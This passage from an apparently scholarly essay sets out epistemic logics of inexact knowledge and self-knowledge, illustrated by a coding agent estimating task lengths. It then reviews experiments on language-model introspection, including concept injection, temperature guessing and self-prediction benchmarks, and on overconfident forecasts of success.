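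Including estimates also helps to model people's knowledge of their own ignorance. Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, observe that people can sometimes name exact claims that they do not know, and that standard models of inexact knowledge leave little or no room for this. In the fixed-margin model, when the true length is 52 minutes, the agent cannot rule out any length from 47 to 57, but 52 is the only one it knows it cannot rule out. For example, it doesn't know that it cannot rule out 55, because the true length might be 47, and in that case it could rule out 55. In the sensor model, an agent with an estimate of 52 knows that it cannot rule out any of the eleven lengths.

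### Knowledge before the estimate is made

Whether the agent knows that it will succeed at a 52-minute task now depends on the estimate the task produces. Spector (2013), in *Margin for error semantics and signal perception*, therefore distinguishes two notions of knowledge. The agent has necessary knowledge of p if it would know p whatever the estimate, and possible knowledge of p if it would know p on at least one estimate. The coding agent has necessary knowledge that it will succeed at tasks of up to 50 minutes, since their estimates are never above 55. It has possible knowledge for every task up to 60 minutes, because a 60-minute task can produce an estimate of 55.

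Spector considers possible knowledge the better interpretation of what people say about knowledge. It also satisfies the KK principle. If some estimate would give the agent knowledge of p, the agent could get the same estimate at every length that the estimate leaves open, so the agent has possible knowledge of p at all of those lengths. Strangely, though, an agent can have possible knowledge of each of two facts without having possible knowledge that both are true. If the length is 57 minutes, an estimate of 52 would rule out 58 and an estimate of 62 would rule out 56, but no single estimate the agent could get would rule out both.

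Williamson's loss of levels returns with necessary knowledge. The agent has necessary knowledge that it will succeed at tasks of up to 50 minutes, but it has necessary knowledge that it knows this only for tasks of up to 40 minutes. Bonnay and Égré, in *Vagueness and Introspection*, find the same pattern when they combine Halpern's "reports" with his second operator, "definitely", which requires truth in every situation with the same outside state. Each operator satisfies the KK principle by itself, but the combination "definitely reports" does not. This matters to a developer who has to promise in advance that the agent will recognise which tasks it can do, because the developer has to allow for the worst estimate and cannot rely on a favourable one.

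### Adding further observations

Baltag and van Benthem develop this approach in *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Imprecise Observation*. They call the mistake they see in the margin-for-error principle the "Centering Fallacy", which is the assumption that the true value lies in the middle of the range that an observation leaves open. Suppose a digital scale shows 82 kilograms and is at most 0.1 kilograms off. Someone who steps on it learns that they weigh between 81.9 and 82.1 kilograms. If they actually weigh 81.9, they can still rule out 81.8, even though the two weights differ by no more than the scale's margin of error.

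The fallacy also explains why, in the two-operator system, exact reflection turned a rough impression into knowledge of the exact length. In the fixed-margin model, the range is always centred on the true length, whereas in the sensor model it is centred on the estimate. An agent that knows both its estimate and the five-minute limit on errors learns nothing more about the length by reflecting on them.

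Williamson replies to such criticisms that people know their own perceptual limits only inexactly, so they don't know precisely which range an observation leaves open. Baltag and van Benthem answer that estimates by eye turn gradually into measurements with instruments, so a principle that holds for the eye should also hold for instruments. Williamson's reply is still somewhat convincing for Magoo, who has no display to read and may be unsure even how tall the tree looks to him. It is much less convincing for a machine that stores its estimate as a number.

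Further observations can also give the agent more precise knowledge than its original margin allowed. Suppose each estimate has a margin of five minutes, and the description of a 57-minute task gives an estimate of 60. This leaves open 55 to 65 minutes, so the agent doesn't know that it will succeed. Comparison with an earlier task then gives an estimate of 53, which leaves open 48 to 58 minutes. Together the estimates leave only 55 to 58, and the agent now knows that it will succeed. If the estimates had been 52 and 62, it would have known the exact length. The gain depends on the estimates having different errors, and running the same estimator again may just produce the same number.

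Baltag and van Benthem therefore limit what one observation can rule out, rather than what someone can know. Under their replacement principle, an estimate of 52 cannot by itself rule out any length close to 52 that was previously possible. *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* likewise treats observation as a change in knowledge, and argues that Williamson's case against the KK principle is no longer convincing once a model separates the initial situation, the observation and the result. Baltag and van Benthem are more neutral about the principle, which their models allow but do not require.

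### Returning to the starting case

Bonnay and Égré (2006), in *A Non-Standard Semantics for Inexact Knowledge with Introspection*, keep the fixed-margin model's situations and its intransitive accessibility relation, and change only how K works inside another K. In the usual semantics, only lengths above 60 minutes, which the agent can already rule out, prevent an agent with a 52-minute task from knowing that it knows it will succeed. They find it implausible that what someone knows about their own knowledge should depend on such remote cases.

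In their centred semantics, a sentence is true or false relative to a pair of situations (w, v), where w is the starting case and v is the case under consideration:

- An ordinary sentence p is true at (w, v) if and only if it is true in v.
- "Not" and "and" work as usual at each pair.
- Kφ is true at (w, v) if and only if φ is true at (w, u) for every u accessible from w.
- A sentence is true in w if and only if it is true at (w, w).

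The clause for K always goes back to w, whatever v is. The word "now" works similarly. In "One day, everyone who is now alive will be dead", "now" refers to the time of speaking, even though the sentence is about a later day.

Positive introspection follows. If Kφ is true in w, it is true at (w, v) for every v, because its truth there does not depend on v. It is therefore true at (w, v) for every v accessible from w, so KKφ is true in w. The same argument proves negative introspection. If Kφ is false in w, it is false at every pair (w, v), so K¬Kφ is true in w. Neither proof assumes that accessibility is transitive. Bonnay and Égré also prove that on fixed-margin models the semantics yields exactly the logic S5, in which knowledge is factive, closed under logical consequence, and both positively and negatively introspective.

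At 52 minutes, the coding agent now knows that it will succeed, knows that it knows this, and so on at every level. The margin-for-error principle remains true for facts about the length, because the agent knows such a fact only if it holds at every length within five minutes of the actual one. The false premise is that the agent knows this principle.

For example, the agent at 52 minutes knows that the task does not take 58 minutes. The sentence "if I know that it is not 58, it is not 57" is true, since the task takes 52. The agent knows this sentence only if it is true at every accessible length, including 57. At 57, "I know that it is not 58" is still true, because K still ranges over the lengths accessible from 52, but "it is not 57" is false. The whole sentence is therefore false at the pair (52, 57), so the agent does not know it.

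The same happens at the lower end of the range with 46 and 47 minutes. The agent knows all the other instances of the one-minute version, such as "if I know that it is not 70, it is not 69", but learns nothing new from them. As Dutant objects, someone in Magoo's position cannot know even a much weaker version of their margin. The agent's actual margin is five minutes, but the agent doesn't know that the margin is at least one minute.

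In the usual semantics, whatever is true in every situation of a model is also known in every situation. Bonnay and Égré use a model with three situations to show that this fails in their semantics. The agent still knows every truth of logic, but it may not know a fact that happens to hold throughout its own model, such as the size of its margin.

*Vagueness and Introspection* explains why by comparing the centred semantics with the sensor model. It proves that a sentence is true in w in the centred semantics if and only if it is true in a corresponding sensor model when the actual state and the estimate are both w. The pair (52, 57) corresponds to a 57-minute task with an estimate of 52. The centred semantics thus describes an agent whose estimate happens to be exactly right but who doesn't know this. The margin-for-error principle holds when the estimate is exactly right, but the agent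 cannot know the principle because, as far as it can tell, its estimate may be off.

Bonnay and Égré also consider a version in which each step along the accessibility relation uses up one of a limited number of tokens. With two tokens, the agent would know that it knows it will succeed only up to 50 minutes, as in Williamson's model, but further levels of knowledge would not lower that limit. This suits a system that can check its knowledge only to a certain depth. It is less clear why an agent that runs out of tokens should have knowledge at higher levels instead of having no answer.

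Another drawback is having to accept negative introspection, which fails whenever someone is confidently wrong. This problem doesn't appear in the fixed-margin model because the model contains no errors larger than the margin. Égré defends negative introspection for someone who concentrates on whether they feel cold, but not for knowledge in general. He leaves open whether a natural semantics could include a margin for error and positive introspection without negative introspection.

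### Restricting the margin to ordinary facts

Another proposal restricts the margin-for-error principle and leaves the situations and the evaluation of K unchanged. Johan van Benthem suggested to Égré that the principle, Kp → □p, where □ is the similarity operator, should apply only to sentences that do not mention knowledge. It would then cover "the task does not take 57 minutes" but not "I know that the task does not take 57 minutes". Inge Arnesen supplied a logic that contains both K and □. Égré adopts the restriction and gives K positive introspection.

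Without the restriction, the principle would also give KKp → □Kp. Together with the KK principle, this would yield Kp → □Kp, which would extend the agent's knowledge step by step to tasks that the agent fails, as in the cold morning argument. The restriction blocks this derivation because Kp is a sentence about knowledge.

The same problem arises for the restricted principle in another way. No published work seems to state this objection, but Baltag and van Benthem show its main step, that a margin for single values makes every similar situation epistemically possible. The objection assumes that each case has an ordinary sentence that is true only in that case, such as "the task takes 57 minutes".

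1. Suppose the agent has a 52-minute task and can rule out 57 minutes. It then knows that the task does not take 57 minutes.
2. This sentence does not mention knowledge, so the restricted principle applies. The sentence must be true in every case within five minutes of 52.
3. It is false at 57, so the agent cannot rule out 57 after all. In the same way, every similar case is accessible.
4. Since K has positive introspection, accessibility is transitive. The agent cannot rule out 57 at 52, or 62 at 57, so at 52 it cannot rule out 62 either.
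5. Repeating this step makes every length accessible, including 300 minutes.

The agent therefore knows nothing about the task's length and does not know that it will succeed. Adding an estimate to each situation would not help if the principle still covered all facts about length. Some 57-minute situation would be accessible from each 52-minute situation, some 62-minute situation would be accessible from that 57-minute situation, and so on.

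The chain stops only where the scale has a gap wider than the margin. If no task took between 61 and 69 minutes, an agent with a 52-minute task could know that it will succeed, know that it knows this, and so on at every level, but it still could not tell a 52-minute task from a one-minute task. A defender could also require the principle to hold only in the actual situation, rather than in every situation the agent considers possible. That would avoid the collapse, but the agent might not know its own margin, which is the drawback of the centred semantics.

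### Which premise each account rejects

The table lists the replies that reject or change a particular premise of Magoo's argument, together with Williamson's own conclusion.

| Account | Premise rejected or changed | Positive introspection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson | The KK principle | Fails | The agent loses a level of knowledge with each margin |
| Restricted closure | Closure under logical consequence | Can be kept | Magoo's simple inferences give no good reason for an exception |
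| Greco and Stalnaker | The margin-for-error principle | Kept | Reliability depends on which conditions count as normal |
| Cohen's single use of the margin | The same margin for inferred knowledge | Can be kept | One use can already make an ideal agent's knowledge exact |
| Dokic and Égré | A single operator for perception and reflection | Kept for reflective knowledge | Reflection must be exact |
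| Sensor model of *Intransitivity and Vagueness* | The margin-for-error principle | Kept | The agent must read its own estimate exactly |
| Dutant | The margin-for-error principle | Kept only where the agent judges its own estimate exactly | Errors must be specified for every level |
| Spector | The margin-for-error principle | Kept for possible knowledge, not for necessary knowledge | Separate items of possible knowledge may not combine |
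| Baltag and van Benthem | The margin-for-error principle, replaced by a limit on single observations | Allowed but not required | The range left open by each observation must be known |
| Bonnay and Égré | Knowledge of the margin | Kept | The agent cannot know even a weaker version of its margin |
| Margin restricted to ordinary facts | The margin-for-error principle for sentences about knowledge | Kept | The agent knows nothing about its position on a connected scale |

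The sensor model best fits a machine whose readings can be inspected. If a coding agent stores its estimate as a number, its developers can read it, compare many estimates with the actual task lengths, and tell the agent how large the errors are. The agent can then know that its estimate is 52 minutes and that this may be five minutes off, without contradiction and without learning the exact length. The centred semantics is less suitable because its sentences cannot refer to the estimate separately from the length.

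This holds only if the part of the agent that answers the user's questions reads the stored number exactly. If a language model instead describes its own estimate in words, the description may be wrong, and Dutant's version is then the better model. Experiments would be needed to measure the size of that second error.

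## Whether language models can report their internal states

It is hard to measure how often language models describe their own states wrongly, because a model can give a plausible description that does not depend on the state it describes. Models can imitate the way people describe their own thoughts in the text they learn from. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The reply listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not have done.

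Researchers call a self-description introspective if it comes from the described state in the right way, but they disagree about what the right way is.

### Guessing the temperature

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They reject the poem example because the six steps most likely came from human accounts of writing. Their positive example concerns sampling temperature, a number the operator sets to control how randomly the model chooses words. The model cannot read this number, and it can't have learned it in training because the operator can change it for each conversation.

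When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 for its sampling temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. Their point was conceptual, and they did not measure how often such answers are right.

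*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a report can be accurate and caused by an internal state without being introspective. In its example, someone takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly says that they have a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too. The paper therefore requires introspection to give information about a system's internal states more reliably than any method available to an outsider who has no special knowledge and uses the same amount of computation or less. A model that guesses its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote about elephants fails this test, because anyone can read the sentence and make the same guess.

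They also measured the accuracy of such guesses. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. Their judgements were no more accurate than chance, or than those of other models that read the same sentences. A correct guess could easily have been wrong, so it fails the safety condition for knowledge even if it counts as introspection on the causal definition.

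Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a report:

- It is accurate.
- It is grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different.
- It is internal, meaning that the state does not affect the report only through text the model has already written.
- It is metacognitive, meaning that it comes from a representation of the state and does not merely put the state into words.

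The temperature guess fails the third criterion. To show how a model could fail the fourth, Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that has become the most likely next word. Its answer would be true, but it would not have recognised its state before completing the sentence.

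Lindsey's criteria concern how a model's internal state leads to its report, whereas Song and colleagues compare the report with what an outsider could find out about that state. A model could therefore meet Lindsey's criteria even if an outsider had an easier and better way to learn about the state.

### Predicting one's own answers

One way to test for privileged access is to see whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow task) to answer questions about their own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character of the reply to a certain prompt would be. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts about it did. Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks.

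A model might have this advantage only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. They gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference directly, by the difference between the log probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, and also by asking it questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

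If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match them better than they match those of a very similar model. The study found that one model's answers matched another's probabilities better when the two models were more similar, but comparing a model with itself gave no further advantage. The result was the same for word prediction.

Most models judged grammar accurately both in their answers to direct questions and in the probabilities they assigned to sentences, but the two measures agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Models seem to answer questions about grammar with knowledge partly separate from what they use to produce sentences. This makes introspection hard to detect with grammar questions, because a model can answer well from what it has read about English without using its own probabilities.

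Newer models did better on a wider set of tasks. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built Introspect-Bench, which tests models without fine-tuning and without letting them reason in writing first. It has four tasks:

- Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of one's own reply.
- Predict which option one would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
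- Identify which of five wordings of a question produced a given reply of one's own.
- Write indirect clues from which a fresh copy of oneself can guess a secret word.

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest scores for predicting words (60.4%) and choices in dilemmas (70.3%), but scored only 42.2% for identifying the wording. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 60.7% for identifying the wording and 58.6% for the dilemmas. Every model scored above 90% on the clue game, so it adds little to the comparison between models.

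This comparison doesn't control for similarity as the grammar study did, so some of the advantage may come from each model's resemblance to itself. In the dilemma task, a model may also predict its choice by thinking harder about the dilemma, without examining itself. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. Naphade and colleagues found that asking a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, for a prediction spread its attention more evenly over the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. Predicting a choice this way would resemble the ascent routine Égré uses to defend reflective knowledge, where a person finds out what they see by attending to the world.

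### Adding a concept to the activations

To check a report about an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore created the state himself. For the concept of bread, for example, he recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. This gave a vector v, a list of numbers that represents the concept. He then multiplied v by a strength α and added the result to the model's activations h at one layer, giving h + αv. In the prompt, he explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" in this way, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

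A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. If the model had mentioned the concept first, it could have noticed the concept by reading its own reply.

When Lindsey injected concepts for 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 reported them correctly in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one, though that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, gave many false alarms and correctly reported injected thoughts no more often than that. Lindsey also injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer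 was no. It did not say yes more often, so the injections had not simply made it more agreeable.

Detection depended heavily on the strength of the injection. When the injection was weak, the model typically said that it detected nothing. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At higher strengths the concept took over the reply. After an injection of "dust", for example, the model mentioned a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. At still higher strengths the text was often garbled. The model also missed some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. It noticed no random vectors until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it noticed only 9 out of 100.

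In another experiment, Lindsey did not tell the model about injection. He inserted the word "bread" into one of Opus 4.1's responses, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But if he also added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations from before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended on its earlier activations, which is evidence of grounding. Yet its claim to have intended the word was false, since Lindsey had chosen it. A report can therefore be grounded in a real internal state and still be wrong about what that state shows.

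### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. They counted noticing an injection separately from naming the injected concept. The ranges in the table run from the worst layer to the best, and the percentages for the two open models leave out incoherent replies.

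| Model | Noticed an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Not given separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its output was "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without access to what it is. On their account, a model names the right concept only because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept.

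Two further experiments support this. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it detected the injection about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often at most of the middle and late layers. Correct guesses also came later in the replies than wrong ones. For injections at one of the layers examined, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after about 43.

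The models' claims to have noticed something are open to doubt. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. The researchers therefore concentrated on layers where it said this about another model much less often. Even there, at one setting, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made any of these false claims, so it does seem to detect some injections. The model always said no without an injection, but injection sometimes made it say yes to questions unrelated to its activations. The absence of false alarms in trials without an injection is therefore weak evidence of reliability.

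### Oddities that come from the prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that concept injection requires privileged access, because the prompt is the same with and without an injection. But they doubt that success also requires what they call second-order computation, in which a model represents something about its own first-order states. In Lindsey's trials, the statements "someone has changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same cases. A simple program that printed the first statement whenever its activations exceeded a certain size might be very accurate without monitoring its states in any richer sense.

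To separate the two statements, the researchers added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern in ordinary trials, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulation through the text" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Llama tended to answer that its activations had been manipulated, while Qwen tended to report no manipulation.

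If the obsession prompts count as similar cases, the safety condition rules out such a model knowing that someone has changed its activations, because its belief could easily have been false. Its belief that its state is unusual could still be safe. Lindsey's fourth criterion requires no more than that, since he accepts a model that represents just one property of an injected thought, such as that it is unusual. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which claim the evidence has to support. Singh and colleagues also concede that a genuine monitor might represent its states correctly without knowing where they came from. They could not run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which could repeat a sentence while naming an unrelated concept that he had injected into their activations for that sentence.

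Their criticism is stronger against a different type of experiment, in which models learn from examples in the prompt to predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' activations. One such study measured whether a model relied more on a fact it had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, or on a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital is Rome. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' representations of the two names in the claim, here "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. The classifiers chose the right one of three categories in 50% of cases for Llama 3-70B, compared with 46% for the model itself, and in 57% of cases for Gemma 3-27B, compared with 48% for the model itself. The models may have been introspecting, but they could have done the task this well without it.

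### Information that does not reach the answer

Knowing whether a state leaves a usable trace in a model's activations helps explain why the model fails to report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and changed its activations on one of them. They asked the model which sentence was affected, and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to identify the sentence from the model's activations. Because OLMo's developers published versions from many points in its training, the researchers could see when the model and the probe each became able to identify the sentence.

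After 8.4 billion words or word fragments of training text, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Before any training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The information is present well before the model can report it. A model this early in training may not understand the question, but the later results show that this isn't the only obstacle. When the researchers changed the activations at a deeper layer of the finished model, its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

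These results make it doubtful that OLMo's success is introspection as Song and colleagues define it, although Rubin and colleagues do not apply that definition. An outsider who trains a probe on the activations does better than the model while running less than half of its layers. But training the probe requires examples of altered sentences, and the definition excludes outsiders with special knowledge of the situation. Whether OLMo's success counts as introspection therefore depends on whether such examples are special knowledge.

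Concept injection experiments also show a gap between the information inside a model and what the model reports. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which a model denied noticing anything, and used its middle layers to estimate what it would have said if processing had stopped there. The odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the last layers reversed this increase.

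*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) describes a mechanism that could produce this pattern. The researchers traced how injecting a concept into a model affects whether it reports detecting something. Soon after the injection, the concept activates many weak signals, which the researchers call evidence carriers. These suppress a smaller set of "gates" in later layers. When the researchers disabled the carriers, the activity of the gates roughly doubled. The gates thus seem to keep the answer at "no" until there is enough evidence to suppress them. This mechanism links the model's internal state to its report, but it does not yet show that the model represents that state as its own.

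### When the report and the behaviour share a cause

Users are more likely to ask a model why it chose one option over another than to ask about an artificially injected concept. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied this kind of question in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They randomly chose how much weight each of 100 fictional characters gave to price, noise and other features, then trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for the characters, such as which washing machine to buy. The training examples showed only the choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model what weight each character gave to the features.

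The model learned to choose as intended long before it could accurately report how it chose. Early in training, its choices already matched the intended weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights that its choices revealed. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report.

The researchers then compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that did not. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate models, the most important layer was the same for both tasks. In the inaccurate ones, it came 11 layers later for choosing than for reporting. This suggests that reports become accurate when the information that guides behaviour is stored where the parts of the model that produce reports can use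 it. The overlap was partial even in the accurate models, which averaged 0.34 on a scale where 1 means that the same parts matter equally for both tasks. The inaccurate models averaged 0.08.

Developers can also train models directly to report their internal states. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, did this for states that researchers can check exactly. Some language models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert a certain layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". In one model, a random guess would have a 1 in 256 chance of being right. He concludes that models can learn to report such states without losing other abilities. He prefers to compare this to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, rather than call it introspection.

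### Whether self-report has a margin of its own

Dokic and Égré's reply to Williamson assumes that reflection is exact about what a system knows through perception. None of these experiments was designed to test that claim, so what follows is inference.

The injection results suggest that models can report an injection only above some threshold strength. Suppose that strengths are whole numbers, with 0 meaning no injection, and that a model can't distinguish strengths that differ by one. At strength 1 it can't rule out 0, so it knows there was an injection only from strength 2. If knowing that it knows requires the same margin, that begins at strength 3, because at 2 the model can't rule out 1. If the model can tell exactly what it knows, it also knows that it knows from strength 2.

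The experiments show that the first level needs a certain strength, which Égré already accepts in the case of feeling cold. His argument depends on the second level requiring nothing further, which none of these experiments tested. Researchers could test this by asking a model, after each report, whether it would also have noticed a slightly weaker injection, and then checking its answer. Unreliable answers just above the threshold would be evidence that reflection has a margin too.

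The OLMo results challenge his view more directly, provided that information in the activations counts as knowledge. If a system knows something when its internal state rules out the alternatives, the partly trained model came close to knowing which sentence the researchers had altered, yet it could not report which one. If its answers show what it knows reflectively, the bridge principle KK′ fails. A defender of KK′ could reply that information the model does not use isn't knowledge, or that the model might know something reflectively without being able to report it. The second reply makes KK′ very hard to test in a language model, because reports are the main evidence of what it knows about itself.

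There is also some support for Égré. Leitgeb suggested that a state and the knowledge of it might be tuned to each other. The models whose choices and reports relied on the same layer come closer to this than the others, and they reported more accurately, though a correlation of 0.83 is far from exact.

Égré's system also has a single operator K for all reflective knowledge. The results of Introspect-Bench raise the possibility that a language model has several separate reflective abilities, each with its own margin. Lindsey likewise found that detecting inserted words and detecting injected thoughts depended most on different layers, and suggests that they use different mechanisms. In that case K would have to be split up too, and the main loss would be closure, which lets an agent combine everything it knows about itself. Without it, an agent might recognise its own wording and predict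 its own choices but be unable to draw a conclusion from both.

There is still little evidence for such a split. Models may score differently on the four tasks because the tasks also require other skills, such as counting words. The difference between noticing a concept and naming it doesn't require a second operator either. With a single K, a model can know that someone injected a concept without knowing which one, just as a person can know that somebody is at the door without knowing who.

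## Whether AI systems can predict their own success and failure

Forecasts of success are easier to check than reports about activations. Researchers can ask a model whether it will solve a task and then let it try, whereas to check a report about activations they first have to find out what the activations represent. Kadavath and colleagues ran early tests of such forecasts in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know", and showed that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly, as Kaddour, Patel and colleagues recount in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). Later experiments cover programming, web research and unsolved problems in mathematics. The forecasts usually contain some information about which tasks a model will solve, but they are nearly always too optimistic.

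### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it succeeds, so that it solves 80% of the tasks it gives itself an 80% chance of solving. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the tasks it solves than to those it fails.

Suppose the coding agent receives ten tasks, gives itself a 50% chance on each and solves five. Its calibration is perfect, but its forecasts don't help a user decide which tasks to give to a human programmer instead. Another agent gives itself a 90% chance on those same five tasks and an 80% chance on the other five, and it also solves only the first five. Its calibration is poor, because its forecasts imply eight or nine successes, but the user could separate its successes from its failures by giving the human programmer every task with a forecast below 85%.

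Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, define three common measures:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into bands, takes the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts. Zero is perfect.
- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting one half. Chance is 0.5 and 1 is perfect.
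- The Brier score is (1/N) Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)², where pᵢ is the forecast for task i, and yᵢ is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. Zero is perfect.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) splits it into a part for each.

| Forecasts for ten tasks, five of them solved | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
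| 90% for the successes, 80% for the failures | 0.45 | 1 | 0.325 |
| 100% for the successes, 0% for the failures | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that always says 50% has a better Brier score than the optimistic one, but its forecasts are useless for choosing between tasks. In one test in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a real agent built on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, stated a confidence of exactly 50% at the start of every task.

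Calibration and discrimination are averages over a set of tasks, so they don't show whether an agent knew, on a particular occasion, that it would succeed. The safety condition concerns cases similar to the present one. If an agent gives each of ten tasks a 90% chance of success and solves nine, the one it fails might be almost identical to the task at hand or completely different from it. Discrimination also depends on which tasks are in the test. The agent with the sixty-minute limit could reach an AUROC of 1 on a mixture of ten-minute and five-hour tasks, but we would learn nothing from that about its forecast for a 58-minute task. An agent with a low AUROC may still know that it will succeed on some tasks, because it may have good grounds for confidence about a few even if it guesses about most.

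A good AUROC may also have little to do with self-knowledge. When the Qwen2.5-7B agents attempted the same task several times, their confidence separated successful from failed attempts with an AUROC of about 0.65. The number of steps taken so far separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.68 in one setting and 0.75 in another.

### Forecasts before the first attempt

Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 Python tasks. The models were overconfident, even though they were warned that failing a task they had said they could solve would be a very serious mistake. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but there was no such trend among Llama or GPT models. Most Claude models were worse at telling these tasks apart than several of the Llama and GPT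 models.

Newer models remain overconfident. Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or their statements were defective. The model's forecasts for the other 87 implied that it would solve about 54. It had solved nine when the effort ended on 1 September 2026. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by forecasting 50% every time.

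The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved four (24%) of the 17 conjectures it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, but only five (7%) of the other 70. Its AUROC was 0.71, though this figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of which used related proofs. Choosing the conjectures with the highest forecasts probably also exaggerated the model's overconfidence, since this tends to select those it overrates.

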